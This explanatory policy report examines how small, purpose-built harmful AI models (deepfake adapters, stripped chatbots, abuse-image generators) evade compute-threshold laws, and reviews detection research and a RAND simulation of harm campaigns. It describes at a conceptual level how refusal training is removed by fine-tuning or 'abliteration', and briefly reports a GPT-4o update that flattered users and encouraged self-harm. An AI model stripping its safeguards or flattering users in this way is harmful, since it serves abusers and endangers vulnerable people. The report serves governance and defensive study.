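# Oversight and evaluation of small, purpose-built harmful AI models

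## What a small, purpose-built harmful model is

A purpose-built harmful model is an AI model that someone has trained, fine-tuned or otherwise altered for a harmful use. Examples include image generators that produce sexual pictures of a particular real person, chatbots marketed to fraudsters, and generators of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). People also misuse general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, but the companies behind those systems built them for other purposes and run them on servers where they can monitor for misuse. Many purpose-built harmful models are small enough to run on a gaming PC. For language models, "small" means roughly under 30 billion parameters.

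The makers of these models usually seem to modify a general model that a company has published instead of training one from scratch. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified versions of published image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of published text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

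### Parameters, weights and compute

A modern AI model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fairly short program that combines them with an input, such as a question, to calculate an output. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one part of the network affects another, and people often use the two words interchangeably. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time to bring the output closer to the desired one, so programmers don't choose the weights themselves.

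Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis to which more than 100 experts contributed.

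Running a finished model costs very little by comparison. The main obstacle is memory, because the weights have to fit on the graphics card. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes and a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 60. A good consumer card has about 24 gigabytes. Quantisation reduces the memory needed by rounding each weight to a coarser value that takes fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, the 30-billion-parameter model takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on the card, with some loss of quality. The 30-billion cutoff is therefore approximate, and it rises as graphics cards or rounding methods improve.

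Another way to produce a small model is distillation, in which a large "teacher" model generates outputs and a small "student" model learns to imitate them. The student keeps much of the teacher's performance but runs on modest hardware. Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, writes in "Guardrails Under Test" (CTC Sentinel, 2026) that a small specialised model routinely outperforms a large general one within a narrow domain, at a fraction of the cost. Hadley is making a point about business, but it would also apply to illegitimate domains.

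### Open weights and guardrails

When a company keeps a model's weights private, people can use the model only through the company's own app or interface. The company can see what users ask for, and it can change the model or switch it off. For example, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI cannot revert those copies.

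Models like gpt-oss-120b are open-weight, which means anyone can download, run, alter and share them. A clinic, for example, can adapt such a model to write medical notes while keeping patients' data on its own machines. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers. A motivated person can still find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere.

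Guardrails are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. A filter is a separate program that scans what goes in or comes out, so it offers no protection once someone has the model on their own computer and can choose not to run the filter. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, so it stays in place when the model is copied, but further training can undo it. Researchers have tried to build refusals that survive further training, and they often report that their defences hold against thousands of hostile training examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attacked these defences, the best lasted only several hundred training steps.

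### Routes to a harmful model

Training a model from scratch on narrow data is the most laborious way to build one. It is mostly pointless for fluent text or realistic pictures, since published general models can already produce both. It makes more sense for models that do one specialised task, such as predicting how a protein behaves.

Fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on a small, chosen set of data, is much cheaper than training a model from scratch. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants better pictures of livestock and fine-tunes an image model on photographs of cows. If the user replaces the cows with photographs of one woman, the same procedure produces a model that generates images of her. The base model can already draw skin, light and bodies because a company paid for that training, so the user only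 has to add her face.

A stripped model is one whose refusals a third party has removed, either by fine-tuning the model or by editing its weights directly, a technique practitioners call "abliteration". Removing refusals adds nothing to what the model knows. It can damage the model's other abilities, and results at the largest scale are uncertain. "Purpose-built" is an awkward label for a stripped model, because it is still a general model that will help with tax returns as readily as with bomb-making. Some people who download stripped models are security researchers, and some are tired of refusals to harmless questions.

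People can also turn a useful narrow model to a harmful goal, sometimes without changing its weights. In 2022, scientists at a drug-discovery company did this as an experiment. They changed the score that their molecule-design software was built to maximise, so that toxicity raised the score instead of lowering it. An inspector who compared the model's weights before and after might have found no difference.

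### How a low-rank adapter works

Ordinary fine-tuning produces a second file as large as the original model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Microsoft, introduced low-rank adaptation, which instead produces a small add-on file called an adapter, or "a LoRA".

The weights in one layer of a model form a grid of numbers, a matrix, with d rows and k columns. Call it W₀. Full fine-tuning may change every entry. Low-rank adaptation leaves W₀ frozen and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. Multiplied together they give a grid the same size as W₀, and the adapted layer uses the sum:

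W = W₀ + BA

Whoever trains the adapter chooses its rank, r. At rank 1, B is a single column, A is a single row, and BA works like a multiplication table in which each entry is its row's number in B times its column's number in A. For a 4-by-4 matrix, eight numbers therefore determine all sixteen entries. At rank r, BA is the sum of r such tables, so a higher rank allows more complicated changes.

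The saving grows with the size of the weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. A rank-16 adapter for it needs 4,096 × 16 numbers for each of A and B, or 131,072 in total, which is 128 times fewer.

Hu and colleagues hypothesized that such a restricted change would be enough because teaching a trained model a new task shifts its weights in only a few independent directions. Their experiments supported this. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, a rank of one or two could be enough where the full matrix had a rank of 12,288. In one set-up, the file they had to store for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would take about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

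An adapter needs the base model it was trained on, so a harmful image generator can exist as two files, a lawful general model and a small add-on that cannot generate images on its own. A user can swap one adapter for another in moments. Anyone can also merge an adapter into the base model and save the result as an ordinary full-size model, which leaves no separate adapter to find. A rule that covers only full models or only adapters would miss one of these forms.

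### Capability, disposition and purpose

Oversight can target what a model can do (its capability), what it agrees to do (its disposition) or what someone made it for (its purpose). Hadley's CTC Sentinel article uses chemistry to separate capability from disposition. A system that reasons like a chemist with a doctorate will understand explosives, because understanding them takes the same competence. Capability limits the possible harm, and disposition determines what a given user gets within that limit. Either can change without the other. In tests by Hadley's group, two models stripped of their safeguards complied with 89 and 100 percent of harmful requests, though nobody had taught them anything new. A model may also agree to everything but answer with confident nonsense. It then provides no uplift, meaning that it adds nothing to what the person could do without it.

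Disposition hardly matters for an image adapter on a home computer, because once the filters are gone, there is usually nothing left to block a request. A harmful adapter differs from a harmless one mainly in its subject and purpose.

Testers can measure a model's capability and disposition by running it, but its purpose depends on what its makers intended, which the weights don't record. An adapter that reproduces a woman's face could be numerically identical whether she trained it for her own portraits or an ex-partner trained it to make fakes. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, distinguish the uses a model's maker intends from its actual and potential uses. Outsiders mostly infer the intended use from the uploader's title and description. Hawkins and colleagues identified almost 35,000 deepfake models on public sites by reading their names, tags and descriptions,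 and for ethical reasons generated no images. This method would miss a deepfake model whose uploader gave it an innocuous label such as "portrait style 7".

Recent research suggests that an adapter's weights are partly readable. *W2T* (2026) shows that simple classifiers can predict some features of an adapter's training data, such as facial attributes or bird traits, from its weights alone. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) addresses the coarser question of the training data's general domain, using a method that needs no candidate dataset for comparison.

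*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), the work closest to this subject, tests whether a detector could flag an abuse adapter without trusting its description or generating any images. The researchers trained harmless adapters as stand-ins, each on one known subject, such as faces in one apparent age group, a kind of plant or animal, a scene or a texture. They expect the signal in the weights to survive simple disguises, such as renaming the trigger word or rescaling the weights, because the adapter needs the part that encodes the subject in order to work.

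All these methods recover the subject of the training data, and how much that reveals about purpose depends on the subject. If a detector could reliably recognise child abuse imagery in an adapter's weights, that would nearly establish the adapter's purpose, since there is almost no innocent reason to train on such imagery, but recognising a woman's face would reveal very little about purpose. The results with stand-ins also don't show how well a detector would work on real abuse adapters, whose makers have a strong incentive to evade it.

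### From developer to user

Several parties are usually involved before a harmful model causes harm. Suppose a company, the base developer, publishes an image model. A modifier with no connection to the company trains an adapter for the model and uploads it to a model repository such as Hugging Face or Civitai. A businessman downloads both files and offers them together as a website, hosted on another firm's servers. An app store carries the phone version, a payment firm collects the subscriptions, and a user supplies a photograph of a classmate.

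The base developer is the only one of these who controls the original training data. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that leaving harmful material out of that data prevents hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. Casper and colleagues judge that filtering out a whole field of science makes a lasting difference, but that filtering for something simpler, such as toxic language, does not. They also read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, and only the gpt-oss report described tests of what hostile fine-tuning could do to the model. Other developers may have run such tests without reporting them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, compared Europe, the United States, China and Britain and found no common standard that requires developers to run these tests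 or report them.

Whoever modified the model knows its purpose best but is often the hardest to find, since a model may pass through many hands in several countries. The repository's operator can inspect and delete the file and its description, but thousands of new models may arrive in a day. Gorwa and Veale rank moderating models among the trickiest problems in platform governance, because a model can both contain illegal content and be an open-ended tool.

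Hosting firms are better placed to see a model in use. Hadley argues in CTC Sentinel that companies that run models for others could reasonably check on customers who make bulk use of models stripped of their safeguards. App stores and payment firms never handle the weights, but they can cut off a service's customers or income. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be accountable when somebody modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

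Because the model is small, a user can skip most of this chain. Someone who downloads a base model and an adapter and runs them at home needs no hosting firm, app store or payment firm, so the repository's operator is the last party that could notice the harmful model. If the same person trains the adapter and never uploads it, the operator can't notice it either. That leaves the user and the base model's developer, who may have published the base model years before.

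## Training-compute thresholds and the models below them

The best-known AI laws focus on base developers, and most of them decide which developers to cover by how much computation was used to train the model. Anyone who trains a model above a set amount, called a compute threshold, has extra duties. The main thresholds are 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California and New York. Training a typical small model takes roughly a tenth to a hundredth of the EU threshold, and training an image adapter takes a hundred-millionth.

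### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules for models and systems. A system is a product built around a model, such as a tool for screening job applicants. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. It uses compute as a proxy for a model's capability.

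The amended law in the European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose model as a "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators presume once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The company behind the model must then test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reprints the relevant articles, also lists lighter duties for every general-purpose model: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Developers who publish their weights under a free and open licence can skip most of the documentation, unless the model is in the systemic-risk class.

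A lower threshold determines which models count as general-purpose. Under the European Commission (2025) guidelines, a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes that the Commission first proposed 10²². Narrow models stay outside the category however much compute they used; the firm's example is a model that only transcribes speech. The research group Epoch AI counted at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that may be above it, according to the technology news site The Stack.

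### The United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), used both parameters and compute. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a model with all of these features:

- broad training data, generally with self-supervision (learning from data that nobody has labelled by hand)
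- at least tens of billions of parameters
- a wide range of applications
- high performance, or the potential for it after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health

A 7-billion-parameter model therefore fell outside the definition, whatever its capabilities. A model with 20 or 30 billion parameters, the largest size this report counts as small, might have met it.

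Companies developing such models had to tell the government about their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, this duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins.

The biology threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. The order doesn't explain the figure, but the drafters presumably thought that a specialised biological model could become dangerous with far less compute, since it doesn't need to learn to write essays or code. The clause was hard to reconcile with the definition, because a model trained mainly on protein sequences is hardly trained on "broad data" and may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. Still, the biology threshold was the only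 one in these laws that depended on a model's training data.

Neither threshold is still in force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a later order rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order on AI security that told agencies to identify "covered frontier models" through classified tests of their ability to carry out cyber operations. Participation is voluntary, and companies that take part give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before they release it to other trusted partners. Direct tests of capability avoid some of the problems with compute thresholds, but this order is still aimed at frontier models.

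California passed its own law, SB 53, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI policy, reproduces the statute, which defines a "frontier model" as a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes any fine-tuning by the developer, so a company can't get under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

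Even without the compute threshold, the law would not cover most harms from small models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, serious crime by an AI acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. This definition would exclude, for example, a service that made sexual fakes of ten thousand women, one at a time.

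The New York State Senate's earlier text of the RAISE Act also counted a model as a frontier model if it was distilled from a larger frontier model and the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. This was a rare attempt to regulate a smaller model because it was derived from a larger one, though $5 million is far beyond the budget of a hobbyist or a small criminal group. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that definition with California's. The law firm Davis Polk reports that Governor Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

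### How far below the thresholds small models fall

A common estimate of a language model's training compute, C, uses only the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, D.

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 comes from counting the arithmetic. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much work, or 4 more. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens therefore uses:

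6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Threshold ÷ this model's compute | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 1.2 | In force |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | About 120 | In force |
| US 2023 order, biological data | 10²³ | 1.2 | Rescinded |
| US 2023 order, other models | 10²⁶ | About 1,200 | Rescinded |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | About 1,200 | Enacted 2025 |
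| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | About 1,200 | Starts January 2027 |

The estimate assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. "Mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their parameters at a time, so for them N should be the number of active parameters. The formula also omits some extra computation on long texts and, if the model is a distilled student, the teacher's compute.

Training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. If the developer trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, training would take 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. That would make it a general-purpose model under the EU guidelines, but still leave it about 16 times below the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A 30-billion-parameter model would need about 56 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. A developer with enough data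 and money could do that, so the threshold doesn't exclude small models by definition, although most fall far below it.

Adapters are much further away. Suppose someone trains one for fifteen minutes on a consumer graphics card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, a round and fairly generous figure for a good card at 16-bit precision:

900 seconds × 10¹⁴ = 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

This is about one hundred-millionth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, which the card would take more than 3,000 years to reach. Cards rarely sustain their top speed, so the real total is probably lower. Counting the base model's compute too would hardly help, because the adapter adds only about one part in a million to the 8.4 × 10²² FLOP of the language model above.

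### When a modifier becomes responsible

The EU could in principle regulate purpose-built models by treating whoever modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one, but the European Commission does this only in exceptional cases. Its *General FAQ* explains that a modifier becomes a provider when the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

For the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, one-third of the training compute is 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 67 years on the same graphics card. Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original developer used. For these cases, the law firm Slaughter and May describes a fallback threshold of one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, and one-third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise. Even the lower amount of compute would take more than ten years on the card.

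The high threshold is reasonable because a small business that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about its returns policy shouldn't have to document the model as if it had built it. But compute is a poor measure of what a modification does. Slaughter and May explain that the one-third figure is only an indicative criterion for whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The criterion would miss the removal of refusals from a very capable model, which could greatly increase its risk while using almost no compute.

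California's law has a similar gap. A "frontier developer" must have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. Someone who downloads another company's frontier model and fine-tunes it with little compute doesn't appear to meet that definition, even though the model was trained with far more than 10²⁶ operations.

### The case for thresholds

Supporters of thresholds mostly want to identify, early on, the few models that might cause a catastrophe. Compute suits this because developers have to plan for it. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists or count its users before its release, but a company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training knows roughly how many operations that will involve. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that lawmakers relied on this in the AI Act's recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of the law.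 The lawmakers expected companies to know before finishing a model that it would cross the threshold.

California's lawmakers had similar reasons. SB 53 requires officials who review its definitions each year to consider whether developers can know in advance that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The legislature also wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A compute threshold meets these aims fairly well, since a university lab or a start-up fine-tuning a published model can see at once that it is exempt.

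Thresholds also save regulators a lot of pointless testing. If a thousand new models appeared on public repositories each day, reviewing each for one hour would take 125 people working eight-hour days, and most of them would be looking at models for drawing cartoon characters or summarising emails. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons takes much longer than an hour and would reveal nothing useful about an adapter that draws cartoon characters.

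These are strong arguments for not giving small models the same tests as frontier models, but they don't show that small models need no oversight. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and training methods let small models outperform much larger ones from a few years earlier. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it tools or more time to reason, neither of which counts toward its training compute. Hooker adds that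 researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so any particular threshold is partly a guess.

Hooker also pointed out that no model in use at the time met the 2023 order's threshold of 10²⁶. This suggested to Hooker that policymakers cared more about the hypothetical dangers of future models than about harm from models people were already using.

The EU now has nearly the opposite problem, because so many models are reaching its lower threshold of 10²⁵. Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it hadn't committed to doing so. An internal Commission note had listed a review among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities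 for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The text in force at the end of July still had the original figure.

This supports Hooker's view that fixed thresholds become outdated, but updating them probably wouldn't help with small models. The European Commission wants its threshold to keep singling out the most advanced models, and California's yearly reviews have the same aim for the state's definition of a frontier model. As ordinary models use more compute, both aims are reasons to raise the thresholds, which would leave small models even further below them.

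Lowering the threshold for the EU's strictest rules to 8 × 10²² FLOP would bring in the 7-billion-parameter model above, but also hundreds of lawful models. Lowering it to 10¹⁶ FLOP would bring in almost anyone who fine-tuned a model at home. Even then, the threshold couldn't separate harmful adapters from harmless ones, because both take the same compute to train.

Hooker mainly argues that compute predicts capability poorly, and so predicts risk poorly. A compute threshold would fail for sexual fakes of real people even if compute predicted capability perfectly, because the harm depends on the adapter's purpose. Hooker's argument applies more directly to chatbots and biological models, where a small model's growing abilities could make it more dangerous.

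### Thresholds as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler reply to critiques of this kind in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but say regulators should use it only as an initial filter for general-purpose models. Models above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, such as capability tests, and the results would determine what the developer has to do. On this view, catching some harmless models matters little because the later tests can clear them.

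A filter can also let dangerous models through, and later tests can correct this only if someone runs them. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include the model's tested capabilities, its number of users and its access to tools. The recital explaining this power, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes it as a complement to the threshold.

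In practice, this designation power would be hard to use against a small, purpose-built model. The model must be general-purpose, and its capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A very popular small chatbot might qualify, but an adapter for making fakes of one person would not, nor would a narrow biological model, however dangerous. Designation also works best when the provider is an identifiable company. The procedure reprinted by ai-act-law.eu lets the provider ask the Commission to reconsider, which suits a business better than an anonymous uploader. The same internal note that made the threshold review a priority for 2026 gave lower priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria.

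The definitions in the California and New York laws don't include a power like this. California officials can recommend a change, but the legislature would have to make it. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their smaller models.

The first-filter argument is therefore a good defence of using thresholds to find frontier models. It is a weaker defence of the overall system, because models below the threshold need some other check and the EU's power of designation covers very few of them.

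### Rules that apply at any size

Much of the AI Act applies regardless of compute. It prohibits some practices, including manipulative or deceptive techniques, social scoring and the untargeted collection of facial images, whether the system runs in a data centre or on a laptop. These bans have applied since February 2025. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Amendments in July 2026 added prohibitions, including a ban on nudification tools that took effect in December.

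The Act also has stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. These rules apply regardless of model size, so they cover a small model that ranks job applicants. Legislators have postponed them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The rules would do little about purpose-built harmful models, because the list of high-risk uses consists mainly of legitimate activities where mistakes can hurt people, including some in hospitals and banks. It has no category for fraud chatbots or generators of child abuse imagery.

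Since August 2026, transparency rules have required people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are fake, and companies that offer generative AI systems to mark the output in a way computers can detect. The marking requirement has a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. A label might stop a political deepfake from misleading voters, but it would do much less for a woman whose classmates are sharing a fake sexual image of her, because the image humiliates her even if everyone knows it is fake.

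## A RAND simulation of harm campaigns on ordinary hardware

Small models escape the strictest rules, but in *Small models, big threats* (2026), Prateek Puri of RAND, an American policy research institute, argues that they can still do a lot of harm. Puri estimated how much computing power someone would need to run four kinds of harmful campaign with models of under 30 billion parameters, and concluded that ordinary hardware would be enough for nearly all of them. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) had already listed small models among five developments that undermine compute-based rules, and Puri added numerical estimates.

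### How fast capable models are shrinking

Puri started with more than 5,000 open language models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. Each model's score was its average on six tests of skills such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. For each date, Puri took all the models that had beaten a given score and noted their 25th-percentile size, meaning a quarter of them were that size or smaller. For a score of 35 percent, this size fell about tenfold in a year. It also fell significantly at the other scores Puri checked, from 30 to 50 percent.

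A score of 35 percent was not very demanding, since the leaderboard's best model scored 52. The data are also old. This set of tests dates from June 2024, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page, and burtenshaw announced the leaderboard's retirement on the company's site in March 2025. In February 2025, Hugging Face had rescored 3,751 submissions because its software was marking some correct mathematics answers as wrong. Some models moved more than 200 places, according to TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*. Puri's web references date from May 2025, so the study probably used the corrected scores.

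Other measurements give a similar rate. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) proposed tracking a model's "capability density", roughly its ability per parameter. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), a fit to 29 open models showed that density doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, the model size needed for a given ability would shrink by a factor of about 12 each year (2^(12/3.3)).

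The model size needed to store facts doesn't seem to shrink in this way. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared 100 open-weight models and found that newer models knew hardly more facts than older ones of the same size. If factual knowledge had followed the densing law, accuracy would have risen by about 15 percentage points a year, but the trend was indistinguishable from zero. A new small model may therefore reason as well as an older large one but know much less, although its user can partly make up for this by connecting it to a search engine.

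In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag may be longer because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. The gap was still substantial in April 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the best open model under 32 billion parameters 42 points on its index and the best proprietary models 57. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that by May, a newer 27-billion-parameter model nearly matched one with 284 billion.

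Companies are also getting better at fitting these models onto cheap devices. Meta compressed its 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer to under 20 gigabytes to run on one consumer graphics card, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026). PrismML compressed a 27-billion-parameter model to 3.9 gigabytes, small enough for an iPhone. The company says this version kept 90 percent of the original's performance, with bigger losses in understanding images, following instructions and using tools, according to The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model*.

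### The simulation

Puri modelled each campaign on real events, so that the amount of content would be realistic:

- **Disinformation:** 50,000 to 100,000 posts over 15 to 30 days, based on a network of automated Twitter accounts that posted about Brexit.
- **Phishing:** 2,500 to 25,000 emails over 15 to 30 days, based on a 2015 fraud in which criminals impersonated employees of Ubiquiti, a networking company.
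- **Sexual deepfakes:** 75,000 to 150,000 images over 50 to 100 days, based on DeepNude, a 2019 app that made fake nudes from photographs of clothed people.
- **Voice cloning:** a fake phone call in which software transcribes the victim's words, writes a reply and speaks it in a cloned voice, all within one or two seconds.

Puri then broke the campaigns down into text, image and audio tasks. To find the cost of each task, Puri ran popular open models, such as Mistral 7B for text and Stable Diffusion XL for images, on a single V100, a data-centre chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2017. A profiling tool counted the operations and the data moving in and out of memory. Adding up the tasks and dividing by the time available gives the speed that the attacker's hardware needs:

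required speed = total cost of all tasks ÷ time available

Puri calculated this separately for arithmetic and for memory. Memory is often the tighter limit, because a language model that is writing one reply at a time has to read all its weights for every token. Take the most demanding version of the Brexit campaign, in which a 30-billion-parameter model writes 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. If the model takes up 15 gigabytes and the card reads 1,000 gigabytes a second, it writes about 67 tokens a second and finishes in less than two days. The arithmetic would take far less time. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so the total is:

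2 × (30 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 6 × 10¹⁷ operations

A consumer card performing 10¹⁴ operations a second would get through this in 100 minutes, and the campaign lasts at least 15 days.

The length of the posts and the attacker's choice of model are uncertain, so Puri used a Monte Carlo simulation. It repeatedly picked random values from set ranges, such as 2 to 30 billion parameters for the language model, and recalculated the result each time. Puri kept the middle 95 percent of the results and then widened the range tenfold in both directions. Raising the upper limit allows for extra work, such as researching the victims, and reducing the lower limit allows for more efficient software.

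A single V100 or Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could handle a large part of the estimated range for every campaign. Ten V100s exceeded the upper estimate for every campaign. Puri says such a cluster would cost a few thousand dollars on eBay, and neither chip was subject to US export controls.

### Why governments can't just lower the limit

Puri's main argument comes from a second experiment on whether governments could stop harmful campaigns by tightening their limits on compute. Puri estimated the compute needed for five ordinary academic and business jobs and reported that each required more than any of the campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop these legitimate jobs.

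The paper's own figures don't support a claim that strong. The table compares Puri's estimates for the ordinary jobs with totals for two campaigns, calculated from Puri's inputs with the formula above. The campaign totals cover only text generation and exclude the tenfold widening.

| Job | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Brexit-style botnet | 10,000 to 600,000 |
| Phishing emails | 1,000 to 750,000 |
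| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10 to 100 |
| Screening a day of email at a 1,000-person company | 100 to 1,000 |
| Recognising objects during 4 hours of self-driving | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Training a recommendation engine | 1,000,000 to 10,000,000 |

Only the recommendation engine clearly needs more computation than both campaigns. The call centre needs much less than either, and the self-driving and protein jobs overlap with the campaigns. The email screening figure also seems to be wrong. Puri multiplies 1,000 employees by 100 emails by 100 tokens and gets 800,000 tokens instead of 10 million. Correcting this raises the estimate to about 10,000 trillion operations, the same as the smallest botnet.

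The argument still holds in a weaker form, which requires only that the two groups overlap. A compute limit that blocked the smallest botnet would also block the protein research. The same consumer card could do the smallest botnet's arithmetic in 100 seconds at full speed, so enforcing such a limit would mean monitoring people's home computers. Puri accepts that compute limits can still help where harm grows with scale, as with mass surveillance or drone swarms.

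A more serious problem is that Puri measured the compute for running models, while the EU, California and New York thresholds count the compute for training them. Someone who downloads Mistral 7B to write propaganda does none of that training. The experiment is therefore more relevant to export controls, which restrict the chips people can use for both training and running models. The case against lowering training thresholds still depends on the overlap in training compute between harmful and lawful models.

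### Whether small models are good enough

The simulation assumes that models under 30 billion parameters can do these jobs well enough, which Puri acknowledges nobody has fully proved. The best evidence is on political persuasion. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 25,982 American adults saw a message of 150 to 250 words from one of 24 language models, a message written by a person, or no message. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo, which were frontier models at the time.

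None of the models in this study was significantly more persuasive than the human writers. Puri overstates the result by citing it as showing that small models were more persuasive than a human control group, when the control group saw no message. A model that matches human writers is still enough for a propagandist who wants to replace paid ones.

Larger models may have done better mainly because they more reliably wrote coherent text on the right topic. Once a small model can do that, extra size seems to add little. Teaching this skill also takes little data. In an earlier version of the study, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a base model on 10,000 ordinary examples made it as persuasive as Meta's own extensively refined version. These findings may not apply to the simulated botnet, because its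 posts were only 50 to 100 tokens, much shorter than the messages in the study, and people scrolling through social media may pay less attention than people taking a survey.

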